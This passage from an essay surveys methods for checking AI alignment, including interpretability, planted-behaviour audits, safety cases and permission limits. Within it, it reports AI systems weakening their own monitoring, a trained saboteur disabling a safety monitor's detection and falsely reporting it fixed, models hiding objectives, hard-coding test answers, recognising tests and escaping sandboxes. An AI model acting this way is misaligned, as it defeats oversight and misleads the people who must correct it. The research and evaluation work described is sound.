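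Independent checks seem to be rare. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Severe tests are also hard to design without some idea of how the system might fail. The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun already suspected that an agent might have learned to run to the end of the level.

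### Judging developers by what they understand

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger (2023) accepted behavioural tests for measuring what a model can do, but not for establishing that it is aligned. Training a model on a difficult task pushes it to show its full ability, but a deceptive model that behaves well already gets a good score, so training has nothing to correct. Hubinger also argued that checking a model for deception means outwitting a capable adversary, which may be harder than training a model that never becomes deceptive.

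The proposal was to evaluate the developer as well as the model. The developer would have to show that it understood what sort of model it had produced and why training had produced it. The more capable the model, the more the developer would have to understand. Developers could gain this understanding by any method, including interpretability, and would still run behavioural tests.

Nobody knows how to prove such understanding, and Hubinger called this a major blocker. One test would be to ask developers to predict how a model will behave in new situations, but they could predict well without being able to explain the behavior, by training a similar model and watching what it does. Success on predictable cases also might not carry over to the rare dangerous ones. In a later comment, Hubinger suggested a weaker standard that would require developers to explain every failure after it happened.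 OpenAI would not currently meet this standard, because it has no satisfying explanation for why its agents weakened their own monitoring. The standard also works only if people can recover from the failures.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared testing models for deceit through their behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of detecting problems such as deception or power-seeking, and bet that it would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. At the time, its researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

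Doctors can use MRI scans without a complete theory of the brain because earlier doctors compared scans with what surgery and the course of an illness revealed. The analogy with AI therefore makes a stronger case for validating a tool on known cases than for understanding the whole model. Interpretability researchers have few known cases to use, because nobody has a large collection of models confirmed to be naturally deceptive.

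In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Pachocki says researchers have no satisfactory theory of how it generalises, and thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. So for now, checking alignment methods empirically is arguably even more important than the methods themselves.

OpenAI's main check is to read the reasoning that models write before they answer, and Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable. Models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any. Pachocki concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. On this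 view, people can deploy systems they don't fully understand, but they should slow down when their ways of checking those systems become less reliable.

### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can test whether auditors are able to detect a hidden problem by planting one. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Amodei reports that some teams used interpretability tools productively.

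People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that replayed it many times. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, often failing because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and the search of training data were both key to success, but an outside auditor usually has neither. Anthropic also acknowledges that it developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the success rates may be too high.

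In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work. When one of those three had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists and reported that the problem was fixed.

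An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for the audit, and a human researcher had two hours to review the results. The researcher identified all five models correctly. The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them, many of which showed other kinds of misbehaviour. The result is encouraging for detecting open sabotage, but Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to evade an audit.

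Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have and conceal one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could name ten possible behaviours at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if one was right.

| What the auditing agent could do besides converse with the model | Success rate |
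|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue many texts that aren't in chat format | 58.0% |
| Have the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Supply the openings of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Alter the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools needed no access to the model's internal activity. Tools that did use it raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

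Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the agent couldn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The interpretability tool showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agents used Haiku, a fairly small model, so a more capable auditor might do better.

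These results show that a tool's success on one planted problem is weak evidence that it will find another. They don't contradict the finding that interpretability was key in Anthropic's earlier game, since the models, tools and auditors were different. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning changes only a small and readable part of a model.

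### Using explanations to predict behaviour

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, they asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function that picks a random number. For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

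The researchers collected many such experiments and asked another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Opus saw the original conversation and, in some trials, could also use one of three interpretability tools. None of the tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The tools nearly always described both the prompt feature and the behaviour. But among the changes that altered behaviour, one tool's descriptions explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Opus had to guess the causal link from the two appearing together, which is the problem the causal hierarchy theorem describes for observational data.

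The result shows that a readable description of a model's activity may give the people responsible no better idea of what the model will do next. It doesn't show that interpretability can't explain behaviour, because the test excluded tools that intervene on a model's internal activity, and interventions supply much of the field's best evidence. The test excluded these tools because using them could come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict.

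### Testing a decision-maker's grasp

Engineers in other industries often justify trusting a system with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that this is no longer true, because teams work under time pressure and AI can generate a coherent document that nobody involved understands.

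Their method, published in August, requires the person who makes the decision to demonstrate an understanding of four things:

- the argument and evidence that the system is safe
- the system itself and the surroundings in which it will operate
- the decision, including what follows if it is wrong
- the reasons for considering this decision and not an alternative

For each of these, the decision-maker has to show five abilities. The table illustrates each ability with the example of a company that wants to use an AI coding agent.

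| Ability | Example of a question that would test it |
|---|---|
| Reason | Why does the evidence about the code monitor support the claim that harmful code won't reach a robot? |
| Explain | Can you describe the argument in your own words to the people who will work beside the robot? |
| Predict | What happens to the argument if the monitor misses twice as much harmful code as expected? |
| Challenge | What could make both the monitor and the human reviewer miss the same fault? |
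| Revise | What would you have to change if the agent could also alter the monitor? |

Other exercises make it hard to approve a document passively. The decision-maker might have to defend the safety case without help from AI, or find the flaw in a plausible argument written by an AI.

Nobody has to understand every detail. Decision-makers can rely on an expert, but they must say that they are doing so and justify it. They also list what they don't understand and record whether the decision depends on each item. Not knowing how an evaluation works internally may be acceptable if only its result matters. If the decision depends on an assumption they don't understand, they must come to understand it, justify relying on someone else, or hold off on the decision.

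Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the experts and decision-makers. They focused on mistakes and scheming, in which an AI covertly works against the people it is supposed to serve.

They began with a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that scheming by its model could not cause severe harm when Google used the model internally. Reviewers had taken severe harm to mean losses of more than a billion dollars, but RobotCorp's limit was ten million. The argument also depended on Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model.

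The team listed 18 objections to its own case. For example, the agent might act faster than people could respond, and four supposedly complementary safeguards might share a weakness, like the sensor in the earlier example. When the team compared its case with guidance on human employees who turn against an organisation, it noticed that it had not considered whether the agent might influence RobotCorp's staff. In the end, the team changed the decision so that RobotCorp would not deploy the agent yet but would decide whether to invest in more controls and evidence.

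The trial therefore suggests that the method can expose gaps in a safety case. The team also wrote tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but never checked whether they worked. It had no evidence about the new controls, so it couldn't assess how strongly the safety case's conclusion was supported. To establish that the method improves safety, researchers would need to show that people who pass the tests make better decisions than people who fail.

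Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who relies on a chief technology officer, who relies on the head of research, who relies on safety engineers. In an ordinary company, someone near the end of that chain may understand the relevant component. Pachocki's account implies that nobody fully understands a large language model, so even the safety engineers must rely partly on tests.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

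Doctors can sometimes rely on a drug without knowing how it works. They used aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists discovered, in 1971, how it relieves pain. American regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still debate how it works. A randomised trial can establish that a drug helps without revealing the mechanism, because chance decides who receives the drug.

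AI companies could run such trials on different versions of a chatbot and learn which versions left people better informed or more distressed, even if nobody could explain the difference. Navaie also uses the comparison with clinical trials, but only to argue that better standards of evidence make claims more reliable. Clinical trials can't cover every kind of patient either.

The comparison with drugs is weaker when an AI system can change after the test or respond to the test itself. Companies update their models frequently, whereas a tablet in a pharmacy has the same ingredients as the one in the trial. RobotCorp's safety case, for example, would require new checks if the company moved from Gemini 2.5 to a later version. An AI system may also recognise a test and act differently in it, which a drug can't do.

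Rare harms also matter more for AI than for drugs. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. Regulators can accept this risk partly because the harm usually reaches patients one at a time, so the drug can be withdrawn once doctors report it. Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so a weakness found in one copy exists in all of them, and an agent can harm people who never chose to use it. Medicine is therefore a good precedent for relying on trials when harm is limited and reversible, but not when a single failure could be catastrophic.

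### Doubts that interpretability can give assurance

Even people who want to understand AI systems may not be able to do so well enough. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda rejects that view. Its supporters are right that a deceptive model can fake its behaviour, but they don't examine interpretability as critically. Interpretability tools make errors, and concepts overlap inside the network, so a search that finds no sign of deception may have missed it.

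Nanda expects neither interpretability nor behavioural testing to make superintelligent systems highly reliable without a breakthrough, though large numbers of AI researchers might produce one. Meanwhile, Nanda recommends combining imperfect methods. Two checks that each miss 10 per cent of deceptive models will together miss only 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but still 10 per cent if they miss the same models. Interpretability is therefore useful if it catches cases that behavioural tests miss, even if it is no more accurate overall.

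By December 2025, Nanda's team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda describes moving to work that serves specific safety goals and that researchers can test on current models. Amodei's scan would also be a practical tool, so the two mainly disagree about how reliable such tools can become. The audits so far better support Nanda's caution, although they mostly used planted problems and the tools are still improving.

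Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that completely explaining a language model is impossible in principle. If readable rules could explain everything the model does, they would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that programmers built in the 1980s by writing down specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that no such rules exist, and that the abilities that make language models valuable are the ones rules can't capture.

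The history shows that the rules people managed to write in the 1980s were weak, but other readable rules might be stronger, including rules that researchers extract from a trained network. Grokking, in which a network replaces memorised answers with a rule, shows that a useful ability can have a compact mechanism. Cheng may still be right that no explanation short enough for a person to follow could cover everything a large model does. But the people responsible for safety don't need to explain everything. They may need to know only whether an agent can delete a file without permission, or whether two safeguards depend on the same component.

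Cheng also points out that James Watt improved the steam engine before scientists had a mature theory of heat, which is a fair example of useful engineering ahead of theory. But boilers kept exploding through the nineteenth century, and engineers could learn from the explosions because each one destroyed only a ship or a factory, and other people survived to investigate. The example supports using poorly understood machines where society can survive the failures.

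Cheng doesn't recommend trusting AI systems that people can't explain. The paper compares AI to nuclear weapons, which countries protect with physical barriers and rules that require several people to act together, rather than relying only on training guards to be good. Cheng argues that companies should likewise limit what an AI system can reach, so that safety doesn't depend on the system's intentions. Li and Zhao apply the same principle by using a separate program to check permissions.

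With such limits, people need to understand less about the model, but they also need to understand the limits. Somebody has to know which systems an agent can reach, whether it could alter the program that restricts it, and what it could achieve by combining permitted actions. This is easier than explaining billions of weights, because people designed the limits. However, AI systems have already broken out of some restricted environments, and a chatbot can encourage someone's delusion without any special permission.
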